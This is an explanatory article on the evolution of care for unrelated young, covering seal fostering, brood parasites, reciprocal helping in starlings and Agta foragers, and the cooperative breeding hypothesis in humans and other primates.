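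Yet the monk seals had only about 1.5 nursing females per 1,000 square metres. Boness had earlier studied grey seals on Sable Island, Canada, where there were 42 in the same area and only about 5% fostered. Overall density therefore can't be the main reason why some seal species foster more than others. It may still matter within a species, because pups can switch mothers only when mothers meet. King and colleagues cite a later study by Boness's group, which found that monk seals were more likely to nurse other pups where females were more densely packed.

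Poor recognition better explains why monk seal mothers swap pups. *Individual variation in nursing vocalizations of Hawaiian monk seal pups* reports field experiments in which mothers did not distinguish their own pups from others by voice. They might recognize their pups by smell, but if so, this does little to prevent the swaps.

Boness expected the pups of mothers who fostered a lot to do worse. These pups suckled for slightly less time and were slightly smaller at weaning, but both differences could be due to chance. A year later, observers saw 17 of the 19 pups whose mothers had spent more than 5% of the nursing period fostering, and 10 of the 11 other pups. With only three pups missing, a real difference in survival could have gone unnoticed.

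If a mother loses little by failing to recognize her pup, it is probably because nearly every female will take in a pup. A pup that loses its mother usually finds another female with milk, and if she gave birth recently, it may even get more milk than its own mother would have given it. Both B and C are then small, so a mother who recognized her pup perfectly would do little better than one who didn't, and selection for better recognition is weak.

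This works only while most females accept strange pups, so it can't explain how the habit began. Boness suggests that kin selection may have started it, since the population is small and females seem to return to the same beaches, but he had no data on relatedness. The system also fails some newborns. The sea washed two pups away from their mothers on the day they were born. Both mothers were soon nursing other pups, but no female took in the lost pups, which died or disappeared within five days.

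### Cuckoos and other brood parasites

Some birds exploit this kind of error. A cuckoo lays its egg in another species' nest, and the chick that hatches throws out the host's eggs and young. Suppose a warbler has five eggs and one looks odd. If she throws out an egg of her own, she loses one chick, but if she keeps a cuckoo's, she loses four. With B = 1 and C = 4, she should keep the egg only if she is more than 80% sure that it is hers. She may well be that sure if cuckoos are rare and the egg looks only slightly odd.

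In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, the warblers rejected most eggs that looked unlike their own but accepted every egg from another female of their species, even before they had laid any eggs themselves. Some hosts of brood parasites have evolved eggs that differ from one female to the next. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* shows that when these differences fall into clear types, a host can make fewer mistakes by keeping only eggs of her own type.

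After hatching, though, reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. Sheehan and Reeve point out that the parents have no chick of their own left to choose instead. Brood parasites show that a parental error can persist even when it severely reduces the parents' reproduction, but these parasites have evolved to cause that error. A lost young kangaroo or seal pup has no such specialized adaptations, and any adults it may deceive are of its own species.

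### Whether "misdirected" is the right word

In *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues at the University of Bern argue that when biologists call behaviour misdirected, they are mainly recording their own surprise. An animal may behave unexpectedly because of its upbringing, what it can perceive or its social situation, or because the reward comes later. Male sticklebacks, for instance, steal eggs from rivals' nests and look after them. This seemingly mistaken care can help them reproduce, because females prefer to lay in nests that already contain eggs.

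Mensah and colleagues argue against calling a behaviour maladaptive before measuring how often animals do it and how it affects their survival and reproduction over the long term. Until then, they would assume it has no effect on fitness, as evolutionary biologists do with most genetic changes.

Surprise at such care is not evidence that it is harmful. But "misdirected" can also describe the mechanism, and researchers can test that without measuring fitness. Little auk parents accepted swapped chicks, so whatever prompts them to feed a chick doesn't depend on the chick being their own. Assuming no effect on fitness is also less reasonable for care than for mutations, because most mutations do nothing that selection can act on, whereas a female who gives milk away probably reduces her fitness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

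A female's rule for deciding which young to care for may be the best available even if accepting unrelated young reduces her reproduction each time it happens. To show that the rule itself is maladaptive, researchers would have to compare the lifetime reproduction of females who carefully check whether young are their own with that of females who don't.

None of the three mammal studies fully meets this test. All three measured how often adoption occurred, although the sea lion figures may include some milk theft. Flatz and Gerber did not measure how much adoption harmed the females and could only model a hypothetical harm. Boness looked for harm and his results were consistent with none, but he followed the pups for only a year and did not measure the mothers' later breeding. The kangaroo study comes closest to demonstrating a mistake, because at least three adopters lost young of their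 own while raising an unrelated one. Even so, a mother who lets young into her pouch without checking may still raise more offspring over her lifetime than one who stops to sniff them while a fox is near.

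## The view that carers gain something in return

Carers may also gain enough from raising unrelated young to offset what they give up. This is most likely when they give up little, for example because they are too young to breed, or have just lost an infant and still have milk.

Researchers have proposed six returns for carers: practice at parenting, help with their own young, access to mates, a future ally, a larger group and a better reputation. Any of these could explain why some animals help non-kin when they could be helping relatives, a choice that neither kin selection nor mistaken identity explains well. Superb starlings in Kenya often do this, although they can tell one another apart by voice and generally prefer to help relatives. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) found in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* that on days when both relatives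 and non-relatives had nests in a helper's group, the helper had, on average, a 39% chance of helping at a non-relative's nest.

### Childcare among the Agta

Researchers seldom test these returns against one another. *Further behavioural parameters support reciprocity and milk theft*, a study of giraffes, notes that few studies of allonursing have tested more than three explanations at once. The best such test of human childcare is a study of the Agta, who live by fishing, gathering, small-scale farming and wage labour in the north-eastern Philippines.

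Page, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Testing adaptive hypotheses of alloparenting in Agta foragers*, asked everyone in six camps to wear a small radio sensor for five to seven days. Each sensor sent a signal every two minutes, which nearby sensors recorded. The researchers counted a contact whenever two people were within 1.5 metres between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. They did this for 1,701 pairs of a child under 11 and a possible carer other than a parent. The carer had to be at least six years old and at least five years older than the child.

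They used these contacts as a stand-in for childcare and tested four explanations:

- Kin selection predicts more contact between closer relatives.
- Reciprocity predicts that people spend more time with the children of households that look after their own household's children. The researchers measured this separately, by following children and noting who looked after them.
- Learning to mother predicts that girls under 16 do more than other people.
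- Costly signalling, the idea that males look after children to advertise their quality to females, predicts that males aged 16 and over do more.

The table gives the results from a single model that includes all the explanations. Page and colleagues call the figures odds ratios, but the model predicts numbers of contacts, so 1.18 means about 18% more contacts. For relatedness, reciprocity and need, each figure compares the number of contacts at values two standard deviations apart.

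| Predictor | All pairs (1,701) | Pairs from different households (1,615) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 1.185 | 1.015 |
| Reciprocity between households | not included | 1.183 |
| Carer is a girl under 16 | 1.26 (not significant) | 1.34 (not significant) |
| Carer is a male aged 16 or over | 0.57 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Need (children per carer in the child's household) | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.09 |

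Relatedness mattered mainly because of siblings who lived with the child. Between households, its effect fell to 1.5%, while reciprocity was associated with 18% more contact.

The links between contact and both need and reciprocity varied with kinship. Greater need went with 49% more contact among full siblings, but only 4% more among distant kin and 1% more among non-kin, and neither of these smaller figures differed reliably from zero. Reciprocity showed the opposite pattern, with 29% more contact among non-kin, 21% among distant kin and 18% among full siblings in different households. We would expect this if siblings benefit through the child and non-kin benefit through what the child's household does for them. A household with many children and few carers needs help most but is least able to return it. Siblings who live in such a household may also do more because fewer people share the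 work.

The study found less support for the other two explanations but doesn't rule them out. The estimate for girls ranges from 25% fewer contacts to about twice as many, so the study could have missed a large effect of practice. Males aged 16 and over had 43% fewer contacts than other carers, the opposite of what costly signalling predicts, but they may advertise themselves by hunting instead.

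The study also lacks a good measure of what carers give up by helping. Having more children at home made no clear difference to how much contact people had with other households' children. People with more carers at home had 35% less contact, although they should have been freer to help.

### Whether proximity is care

To check the sensors, researchers watched five of the children wearing them. The sensors recorded these children within three metres of their mothers 34% of the time, and the observers recorded 37%. The figures for fathers were further apart, at 11% and 19%. The sensors are therefore fairly good at recording who is near a child, but not what that person is doing.

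In separate observations of 40 children under six, carrying, feeding, cleaning and playing made up 12% of the interactions with infants and 8% of those with older children. In just over half of the interactions, the other person was only nearby. Page and colleagues argue that this still counts as care, because someone sitting near a toddler can step in when necessary and leaves the mother free to do other things. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* uses the more cautious term "close-proximity networks" for what the same kind of sensors measured among the Agta and the BaYaka of Congo.

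Even if sitting near a child counts as care, the carer gives up very little, so a very small benefit in return would be enough to explain it. Care by unrelated individuals is puzzling mainly when they give up milk, food or their own chances to breed, and the Agta data provide little evidence about that kind of care.

The measure of reciprocity has a similar problem, because it also includes time spent near children. If two families spend their days together because the adults are friends, each family will often be near the other's children, and this will count as reciprocity even if nobody is repaying anything. The researchers controlled for whether the two households lived in the same cluster of shelters, but that only partly solves the problem. They also did not test whether help given at one time led to help received later.

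If childcare by non-kin is a form of insurance against bad days, it should be more common in mobile camps, where people store little food, than in settled ones. Page, Migliano and colleagues (2022) later tested this prediction in *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* by observing 78 Agta children under six. Grandmothers and sisters gave more care in settled camps and male relatives gave less. The researchers saw little support for the insurance idea in these results. Grandmothers in settled camps also had fewer dependent children of their own, so they may have had more time to help.

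### Help that comes back years later

Reciprocal help benefits the helper on average when pB > C, where p is the chance that the help is returned, B is the value of the returned help, and C is what the helper loses by helping. If B is three times C, the recipient must return the help more than one time in three.

Among animals that help at the nest, superb starlings provide the best evidence that carers gain something in return. Earl and colleagues analysed 20 years of records on 563 helpers at 410 nests. In most cooperatively breeding birds, helpers become breeders and don't go back to helping, but 73% of the starlings with complete life records switched between the two roles more than once. A bird that received help could therefore return it. Observers saw help returned in 142 of the 528 pairs where this was possible, on average 272 days later. After allowing for kinship, helpers spent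 about 2.7 times as much time helping breeders with whom they had a reciprocal relationship.

Such relationships are hard to detect. The researchers needed 27 breeding seasons of data to find reciprocity but only three to find a preference for kin, so short studies that find no reciprocity are weak evidence against it. This matters for allonursing because, in 2015, King and colleagues knew of no published case of unrelated wild mammals reciprocally nursing each other's young. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity rule* has since reported that semi-captive reindeer mothers tended to nurse the calves of mothers who nursed theirs, although the pattern was clear in only one of three groups.

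The starling analysis counts a pair as reciprocal regardless of which bird helped first, so birds with a lasting preference for each other's company would produce much the same result as birds repaying help. Females that stay in the group where they hatched never breed there, so other birds cannot repay them in kind. Since 55% of the help these females gave still went to non-kin, they must be helping for some other reason.

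### Males, infants and mates

If caring for infants attracts mates, males who do more of it should father more young, even when the infants they care for are not their own. Mountain gorillas are a good species for testing this because males don't favour their own infants over other males'. In *Caring for infants is associated with increased reproductive success* (2018), Rosenbaum, Vigilant and colleagues measured how much time 23 males in Rwanda spent grooming infants or resting in contact with them in 2003 and 2004. They then used DNA to count the infants each male had fathered by 2014.

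A male in the top third for contact with infants would father an estimated 5.5 times as many infants as one in the bottom third, after allowing for age, rank and opportunities to breed. A male in the middle third would father only 1.16 times as many. Without the three dominant males, the figures were 5.65 and 2.9. Being within two metres of an infant made no difference, so the result isn't just due to successful males staying close to mothers.

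Females could benefit from preferring such males, because a male who tolerates infants may be more likely to defend them. About 20% of infant deaths in this population are killings by males, nearly always from outside the group. But sociable males might just be better at both befriending infants and finding mates. Infants usually start these contacts, so the measure may also partly reflect which males the infants like.

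The timing is also a problem, because the researchers counted infants born from 1985 onwards, and some of the fathering came before the contact that is supposed to explain it. Rosenbaum and colleagues reply that males with more of their own infants in the group did not spend more time with infants, and that some of the males were only beginning to breed. These are reasonable points, but the model estimates nine effects from 23 males, so the figure of 5.5 is probably much less certain than it looks.

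Misdirected care could also be part of the explanation. Gorilla groups with several adult males may be fairly recent. When each group had one male, any infant in it was almost certainly his, so he had no need to tell infants apart. Males may have kept caring for infants without telling them apart in groups with several males, where doing so now happens to help them reproduce.

Evidence from macaques is mixed. Kerhoas, Kulik and colleagues (2016), in *Mother-male bond, but not paternity, influences male-infant affiliation in wild crested macaques*, followed 30 infants in Indonesia. Males approached or groomed infants more when the mother was nearby and when they had a close relationship with her. Whether the male was the father made no difference. This fits the idea that males are trying to impress the mother. But Kerhoas and colleagues had suggested that low-ranking males might care for infants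 to get matings, and high-ranking males did more of the caring. They also didn't test whether the mothers later mated with these males.

Male Japanese macaques rarely care for infants. *Male care in a free-ranging group of Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)* (Nakamichi, Ueno and Yamada, 2021) describes 17 cases in 30 years. In 15 of them, the infant was the daughter of a low-ranking mother and was not related to the male on her mother's side. Some of the males groomed with the mother both before and after they began caring for her infant. Others never groomed with her, so their care is hard to explain as courtship.

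In humans, a stepfather's investment in his partner's children could be a way of keeping the partner. It is less clear that men use childcare to show off. Page and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane fathers in Bolivia, who gave the most care when the mother was away and couldn't see it.

A reputation for being helpful could also bring friends or allies rather than mates. If so, people should give more care when others are watching, and the onlookers should later treat them better. The Agta study tested only whether males were advertising to females, so reputation remains the least tested of the six returns.

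### Practice at parenting

If adoption is practice, adopters should mostly be young females with little experience, and they should later raise more of their own young than they would have otherwise. Northern elephant seals fit the first prediction. In a crowded colony at Año Nuevo in California, 24% to 47% of pups became separated from their mothers each year from 1977 to 1980. Observers marked 572 of these pups. Only 5% found their mothers again, while other females adopted or often cared for 27%. Most foster mothers were young and had little or no experience raising a pup.

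However, adopters were most often females who had lost their own pups, and young mothers may lose pups more often. In harbour seals, *Influence of storms and maternal size on mother pup separations* found that 73% of smaller mothers, who were presumably younger, were separated from their pups, compared with 33% of larger ones. If females foster only after losing a pup, most foster mothers could be young even if they learn nothing from fostering.

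King and colleagues report that in most studies of other species, the females who adopt after losing their young are the more experienced ones. These females have less to learn, so practice is a poor explanation for why they adopt. *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate* describes a case that fits the practice explanation better, in which a female who was not yet fully adult took on the calf of a dead mother with whom she had no close social or family tie. But this is a single case, and a misdirected maternal response would explain it equally well.

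Few studies have tested whether practice in caring for young helps carers raise their own later. Page and colleagues cite one in which first-time Mongolian gerbil mothers reproduced more successfully if they had earlier helped with other females' pups. In other research they cite, young cotton-top tamarin helpers were often clumsy and didn't seem to improve, and Maya girls who did more childcare did not go on to have more surviving children. Even where practice does help, a young female could usually get it by looking after her own siblings. Practice better explains care for non-kin in animals such as seals, which don't live in family groups.

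### Allies and larger groups

An infant could bring its carer an ally by helping the carer bond with another adult, or it could grow up to be an ally itself.

Male Assamese macaques in Thailand use infants in their dealings with each other. One male carries an infant to another, or approaches a male who has one, and for two or three seconds both lift it, touch it and chatter their teeth at it. Neither male sacrifices much by doing this. Kalbitz, Schülke and Ostner (2017), in *Triadic male-infant-male interaction serves in bond maintenance in male Assamese macaques*, recorded 919 of these encounters. When a lower-ranking male approached a higher-ranking one, the two stayed close together for an average of 186 seconds if they handled an infant and 120 seconds if they didn't. Males with stronger bonds handled infants together more often. But pairs who did so more in one year did not spend more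 time together the next year, so the behaviour may help maintain bonds without creating them.

Raising an ally from infancy takes far longer. If a young ape needs ten years to become useful in a fight, and the ape and its carer each have a 90% chance per year of surviving and staying in the group, the chance that both are still there after ten years is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. The alliance would have to be worth more than eight times what the carer gave up to provide the care, even if the young ape always returned the help. At the same survival rates, there would be an 85% chance that both partners were still present after the starlings' average gap of 272 days. An adult who needs an ally would usually do better to groom another adult, as the vampire bat BD did before she adopted her partner's pup.

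The wait is much shorter in pied babblers, small birds of the Kalahari that become adults at one year old. They live in groups of about four adults, all of which help feed the chicks of one breeding pair. Some groups steal chicks from their neighbours. While the two groups are displaying at each other, a bird from the stealing group slips behind the other group, finds a chick and leads it away with food and a feeding call. Its new group then raises the chick, which is usually unrelated to them and may later help raise their young.

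In *Kidnapping intergroup young* (2022), Ridley, Nelson-Flower and colleagues studied 61 groups over 16 years. They found that groups that failed to breed kidnapped most often, as expected if the birds kidnap to keep up their numbers. Only one group that had raised a chick of its own that season also stole one. Groups also had good reason to avoid failing, because those that raised no chicks in a season died out or broke up before the next one in 40 of 110 cases, compared with 4 of 159 cases for groups that raised at least one.

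Losing a brood might also leave birds in a hormonal state that makes them want any chick. This seems to happen in emperor penguins, which often steal chicks after losing their own but usually keep them for only a few hours. But babbler groups that failed to breed were also more likely to accept wandering adults, and parental hormones would hardly explain that.

An extra bird helps the group to survive, but it may also become a rival for breeding. Ridley and colleagues worked out when the first effect outweighs the second. In a surviving group of two males and two females, assumed for simplicity to be unrelated, each bird has a one in two chance of being the member of its sex from which a given future descendant comes. A stolen chick of the same sex reduces this to one in three, and a chick of the other sex leaves it at one in two. Since either sex is equally likely, the average is 5/12. Kidnapping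 therefore benefits a bird only if it raises the group's chance of surviving by a factor of at least 1.2 (1/2 ÷ 5/12). Relatedness within the group barely changes this factor, which is 1.19 if the four birds are half-siblings.

The researchers estimated that a group had a 69.7% chance of surviving if it raised no chicks and a 91.9% chance if it raised one. That is 1.32 times as high, enough to make kidnapping worthwhile. However, groups that raise a chick probably also have better territories or healthier adults, which a stolen chick wouldn't provide. When the researchers compared groups of two adults with groups of three, survival was only 1.055 times as high in the larger groups, too small a difference to make kidnapping worthwhile. Kidnappers also kept the chick in only 40% of cases.

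Another problem with explaining care by the benefits of a larger group is that every member shares them, including any that leave the feeding to others. These benefits also don't explain why the starlings clearly preferred some unrelated breeders in their groups to others.

### Comparing carers with non-carers

With six possible returns, researchers can find one to fit almost any case after the fact. A young female that adopts may be practising, an experienced female may be investing in a partner, and a male may be courting the mother. Such an explanation is much more useful when it predicts in advance who will give care, to whom, and when the carer will benefit.

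The best evidence would be that carers have more offspring over their lifetimes than similar animals that don't give care. Comparing the two groups isn't enough, because a healthy, well-fed or high-ranking animal is probably better able both to care for a stranger's young and to have more of its own. Adopters are also scarce. Boness cites a study of western gulls that found only ten foster parents in seven breeding seasons, too few to show whether fostering harmed them.

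Elephant seals could provide a fairer comparison. When a storm scatters pups, luck partly determines whether a female who has lost hers comes across an orphan. Among females of the same age and size who lost a pup in the same storm, researchers could compare how many pups adopters and non-adopters raised in later years. If adoption is useful practice, the adopters should raise more, and the difference should be largest among first-time mothers. For gorillas, researchers could measure a male's contact with infants, count only the infants he fathers afterwards, and check whether the mothers of the infants he groomed were especially likely to bear his later offspring.

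Reciprocity is easier to test by experiment. Earl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played recordings that made one dwarf mongoose seem to keep watch more often than it did. Its group mates groomed it more later that day. Researchers could run a similar experiment with starlings, using recorded calls to make a bird seem more or less helpful at a nest, and then check whether the breeders there help that bird when it next has chicks.

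## The view that shared child-rearing widened care in humans

A carer who needs something in return has good reason to be choosy about whose children to help. The American anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that humans also have a more general readiness to help the young, which evolved because our ancestors could not raise children without such help. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik of the University of Zurich have developed this idea, known as the cooperative breeding hypothesis, and tested parts of it on other primates.

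The hypothesis is compatible with kin selection, since the first helpers may well have been grandmothers, fathers and older siblings. According to the hypothesis, a long dependence on helpers also changed mothers, infants and other adults in ways that made people responsive to children in general.

### Why mothers needed help

Chimpanzee mothers give birth every five or six years and orangutans about every eight, according to *Lonely, stressed-out moms* (Bridgers and Fox, 2024). In the six hunter-gatherer societies it cites, the gap is only three to four years, although human children take longer to grow up. If a mother gives birth every three and a half years, and her children all survive and need food from others until they are 15, she will have four or five dependent children at once.

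Even two parents may not be able to feed their children without help. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* cites Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who found in fieldwork among South American hunter-gatherers that a husband and wife could not get enough food for their family on their own. Illness, injury and bad luck made a hunter's catch vary widely even over 90 days, so families had to share.

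Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue from brain size that extensive help with raising young must have come before very large brains. Primates with bigger brains grow up more slowly and have fewer young. Beyond some brain size, births can no longer keep up with deaths and the population dies out. Burkart and colleagues cite an estimate of 665 cm³ for this limit in primates whose mothers raise their young alone. Female gorillas' brains are below it, at about 434 cm³, while women's are well above it, at about 1,213 cm³. Across primates, mothers who get more help stop nursing sooner and so can conceive again sooner. Burkart and colleagues also cite dental evidence that australopithecines, who had small brains, were already weaning their young earlier. A richer diet could have supplied the energy for a bigger brain,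 but they doubt that a woman with a helpless infant could have hunted or gathered enough for both of them.

The 665 cm³ limit is an extrapolation, as no living ape that raises its young alone has a brain close to that size. Bridgers and Fox also mention that the link with birth spacing has been challenged, because more help seems to reduce the energy a mother spends without shortening the gap between births. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, ask why the energy saved should have gone into brains. Marmosets and tamarins, the only other primates that breed cooperatively, have small brains and produce more young than any other primates. The 2025 paper partly answers this by treating help as removing an obstacle to bigger brains, but doesn't explain why bigger brains were worth having. The cause of our large brains matters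 less here, though, than whether mothers depended on help, and the short birth intervals and the food shortfall make it quite likely that they did.

### How mothers, infants and helpers may have changed

In roughly half of primate species, mothers let other group members carry their infants. Humans are the only apes that share newborns or have others feed them, according to *Cooperative Breeding*, an entry from CARTA, a research centre on human origins. Other ape mothers keep their newborns to themselves, so other group members have little chance to become attached to them.

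*The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020) suggests that by about two million years ago, mothers who accepted help were having more children. Sharing a baby would also have affected the helpers, because contact with infants can produce hormonal changes like those in mothers. A few hours of close contact with a grandchild raises a grandparent's level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. In marmosets, oxytocin rises in every member of the group after a birth.

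Mothers who relied on help also became more sensitive to whether they would get it, and in many traditional societies some mothers abandon a newborn when conditions are bad. An infant therefore had to keep its mother committed and win over other people too. The infants who were best at reading and pleasing potential carers were more likely to survive.

Marmosets provide some evidence for this step. Their young babble in long streams of adult-like sounds that could attract predators. They babble most around weaning, when they most need food from helpers, and adults are more likely to approach a babbling infant. In one experiment, researchers separated marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day over the first two months. They used recorded parental calls to answer one twin reliably and the other less consistently. The twin that got reliable answers developed mature calls faster.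 Infants can evidently learn which sounds get a response, though the experiment can't show that selection shaped human infants in the same way. Hrdy and Burkart call their reconstruction speculative.

The shared child-rearing view, if right, helps explain why human care would extend to unrelated children. Food from a stranger is as useful to an infant as food from its aunt, so selection would favour infants who could appeal to anyone nearby. Adults who regularly handled other people's babies would also become more responsive to them.

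### Who looks after hunter-gatherer children

Today's hunter-gatherer societies offer the best available picture of how people shared childcare before farming. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* compares the Agta and the BaYaka with several other societies, including the Efe of Central Africa and the Hadza of Tanzania. Siblings gave 28–32% of the care that children received from people other than their mothers, and unrelated campmates gave 30–40%. Fathers gave less than 20%, and grandmothers gave 2–21%. The exception was the Martu of Australia, where siblings gave less care, but 70% of the children sampled had no sibling over five.

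To make the societies comparable, the researchers expressed each figure as a share of all non-maternal care and added up everyone in a category, so a large category can have a high total even if each member gives little care. For example, if a child has one sibling who gives 10% of this care and 20 unrelated campmates who give 1.5% each, the campmates give 30% in total. The real pattern is similar. An average unrelated Agta campmate accounted for 1.8% of a child's time near people other than the mother, less than the average for any category of relative. Two or three unrelated campmates usually did much more than the other unrelated campmates, and relatives of all kinds together accounted for about 70% of the time.

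The shares have the same denominator but measure different things. The Agta and BaYaka figures come from sensors that recorded who was within three metres of a child under four. The Hadza figure for unrelated carers comes from a study of who held infants, and the figure for the !Kung of southern Africa comes from a study of who responded when infants cried. "Unrelated" means a relatedness of less than 0.125, so it includes some distant kin, such as a cousin's child. Still, these different measures give similar results, which is reassuring.

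Much of this care takes little effort. People under 17 provided more than half of it, often in playgroups that they had joined for fun. More demanding care stays closer to the mother. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, followed 40 children under five in one !Xun village in Namibia and one Baka village in Cameroon. Anthropologists have often described the !Xun and their neighbours as relying on mothers and the Baka as sharing childcare widely. Every 30 seconds, an observer noted whether anyone had held the child. For children under 30 months, the results were:

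| Who held the child | !Xun | Baka |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 27% of intervals | 28% of intervals |
| Anyone else | 15% | 24% |

Among the Baka, mothers did more of the holding than everyone else combined. But in sensor data on Agta and BaYaka children, mothers accounted for only about a fifth of the time the children spent near other people. Tanaka and colleagues also saw Baka women nurse other women's babies. The women who nursed them included an aunt and two grandmothers, and the only one who was not kin had married the baby's great-uncle.

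The two villages are more alike than they are reputed to be, and they differ in how much care other people add to the mother's.

### Why camps contain so many non-relatives

Non-kin can provide so much of the care only because so many of them live in the same camp. Hill, Walker and colleagues analysed 32 present-day foraging societies in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (2011) and found that most members of a residential group were genetically unrelated. Members of either sex might stay in the group where they grew up or leave it. *Unique social structure of hunter-gatherers explained* (2015) points out that this low relatedness is surprising, because people depend on close kin to raise children and generally prefer to live near them.

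Dyble, Salali and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation in *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands*. In their computer model, relatedness in the camp falls when men and women have an equal say in where to live, even if everyone tries to live with as many kin as possible.

Adults in a camp can be less closely related when women and men have an equal say in who joins. Suppose four couples share a camp, and no husband is related to his wife. If men decide who joins, the camp may consist of four brothers and their wives. Six of the 28 pairs of adults are then siblings, and average relatedness is about 0.11. If women have an equal say, a man may bring in his brother, whose wife brings her sister, whose husband brings his own brother. Every couple still lives with a sibling of the husband or wife, but only three pairs of adults are siblings, so the average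 falls to about 0.05. The first man now has no blood tie to the children in two of the other three households.

Dyble, Migliano and colleagues, in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, found that Agta adults had an average relatedness of 0.074 to the other adults in their camp and 0.112 to the children. The comparable figure for meerkat groups is 0.34. Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping a random meerkat in the group if the benefit is more than about three times the cost. For an Agta adult helping a random child in the camp, the benefit would have to be more than about nine times the cost, and higher still if the average includes the adult's own children, as it appears to. Kin selection would therefore favour helping all young alike much less readily in people than in meerkats.

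Marriage gives people a further interest in their campmates. A woman shares no recent ancestry with her sister's husband, but his future children with her sister will be her nieces and nephews. When the researchers included such ties, an Agta adult was on average about 15% as closely related to a campmate's future children as to their own. These ties give people a genetic reason to cooperate with in-laws, but no genetic stake in children unrelated to them.

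Parents in an Agta camp would find help on far fewer days if they accepted it only from kin. An average camp has seven households, so each family has six neighbours. Suppose two of these are close kin, and each neighbour has a one in three chance of being free to help on a given day. A family that accepts only kin would find help on 56% of days (1 − (2/3)²), while one that accepts any neighbour would find it on 91% (1 − (2/3)⁶). The neighbours still need a reason to help, and the Agta test of rival explanations suggests that they often do so in return for help with their own children.

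If reciprocity explains this care, people may not need a general readiness to help children. Hrdy's hypothesis has to explain what reciprocity does not, such as why a person would be willing to look after a child whose family has done nothing for them.

### Giving food in 15 primate species

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested whether species that share childcare are more generous in general. They gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. Food sat on a board out of reach, which for the animals meant outside the cage. One individual could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others but could not get any itself, because the food was too far from the handle and the board slid back when the puller let go.

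Each group had five test sessions of 70 trials and five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. The researchers counted food deliveries in the last two test sessions, after the animals had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling brought them nothing. They included only individuals that pulled significantly more often when there was food to give.

In the last regular session, the lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6% of trials. Ruffed lemurs and lion-tailed macaques delivered no food in the last two regular sessions. How much care infants received from group members other than the mother predicted these differences far better than brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting or strong bonds between adults. The children, aged four to seven, fitted the pattern for the other primates fairly well.

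The main weakness is the small number of independent cases. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that all the cooperative breeders in the sample, apart from humans, came from one family, the marmosets and tamarins. The analysis allowed for shared ancestry, but it couldn't rule out that something else about this family made its members generous. Thornton and colleagues add that the measure of care includes care by fathers, so fathers may explain the pattern as much as helpers do.

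They also argue that the task has little to do with life in the wild, where marmosets and tamarins give food almost entirely to the young, usually by letting a begging infant take it. When one adult gets food from another, it is mostly the dominant female stealing it. This is a serious objection to the claim that shared care makes animals generous towards everyone, but it matters less for the narrower claim that shared care makes adults ready to feed any young in their group. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* notes that marmosets often call the young over and hold out food for them, rather than just letting them take it.

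Results can also depend on the task. Cotton-top tamarins pulled the board for one another in Burkart's experiment, but *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists them and meerkats, both cooperative breeders, among the species that failed other tests of generosity. By contrast, the azure-winged magpie, a cooperative breeder from a separate lineage, does give food to others.

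Bonobos are useful for testing a rival theory, described in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, that generosity arises as a by-product of selection against aggression. They are often cited as an example of such selection, but bonobo mothers raise their young largely alone. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports no sign of generosity in either the board task or a choice task. Burkart's hypothesis predicts this result, though another null result from an ape adds little to the number of independent evolutionary origins.

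### From kin to non-kin

Even if shared care made these monkeys generous, most of the recipients in the experiment were relatives, since a typical marmoset or tamarin group is a breeding pair and its offspring. Burkart and colleagues give two reasons why human generosity might have extended beyond family. First, unrelated animals that join a group of cooperative breeders often help as much as the relatives do. Second, human camps contain several couples, each with obligations to in-laws, so a helpful disposition "may have become generalized toward all in-group members".

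Animals that join a group of non-relatives and help raise its young are the better evidence, since they show that helping doesn't require kinship in some species. However, they may help so that the group lets them stay. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that in some species, others punish individuals that don't help.

The explanation also depends on whether shared care began before camps included many unrelated people. If early human groups consisted mainly of close relatives, selection could have favoured helping any child in the group, and people could have kept the habit as camps became more mixed. If camps were already as mixed as those of the Agta, kin selection would have been too weak to produce such a habit unless helping took very little from the carer or greatly benefited the child. Nobody knows how closely related people in these groups were two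 million years ago. Dyble and colleagues think that humans probably came to share childcare in a very different way from other mammals, which would make marmosets a poor guide to this step. If camps did become more mixed, selection should then have favoured carers who were choosier about which children they helped, unless providing the care also benefited them.

Social norms may explain the same behaviour. People in many societies teach children to share and look after younger ones, and they disapprove of adults who refuse to help. The Zurich children had already received years of such teaching, although the researchers kept teachers out of the room. Burkart and colleagues argue that small groups whose members all know one another can cooperate without special mechanisms such as punishment. They think these mechanisms became necessary only in large, anonymous societies, but their experiment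 did not test this argument.

Hrdy and Burkart point out that babies make an effort to help others by nine months, before anyone could have taught them many rules. But helping an adult is different from caring for an infant. Their account also gives learning a large role, because children become more attentive to others partly through rewards from carers. The account is therefore compatible with large differences between societies, which makes it hard to separate from an explanation based on norms.

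A clearer test would study adults in societies where custom leaves babies to their mothers. Hrdy's hypothesis predicts that adults who happen to spend a lot of time near an unrelated baby will become more willing to care for it, even when nobody is watching. If norms are the main cause, that time should make little difference.

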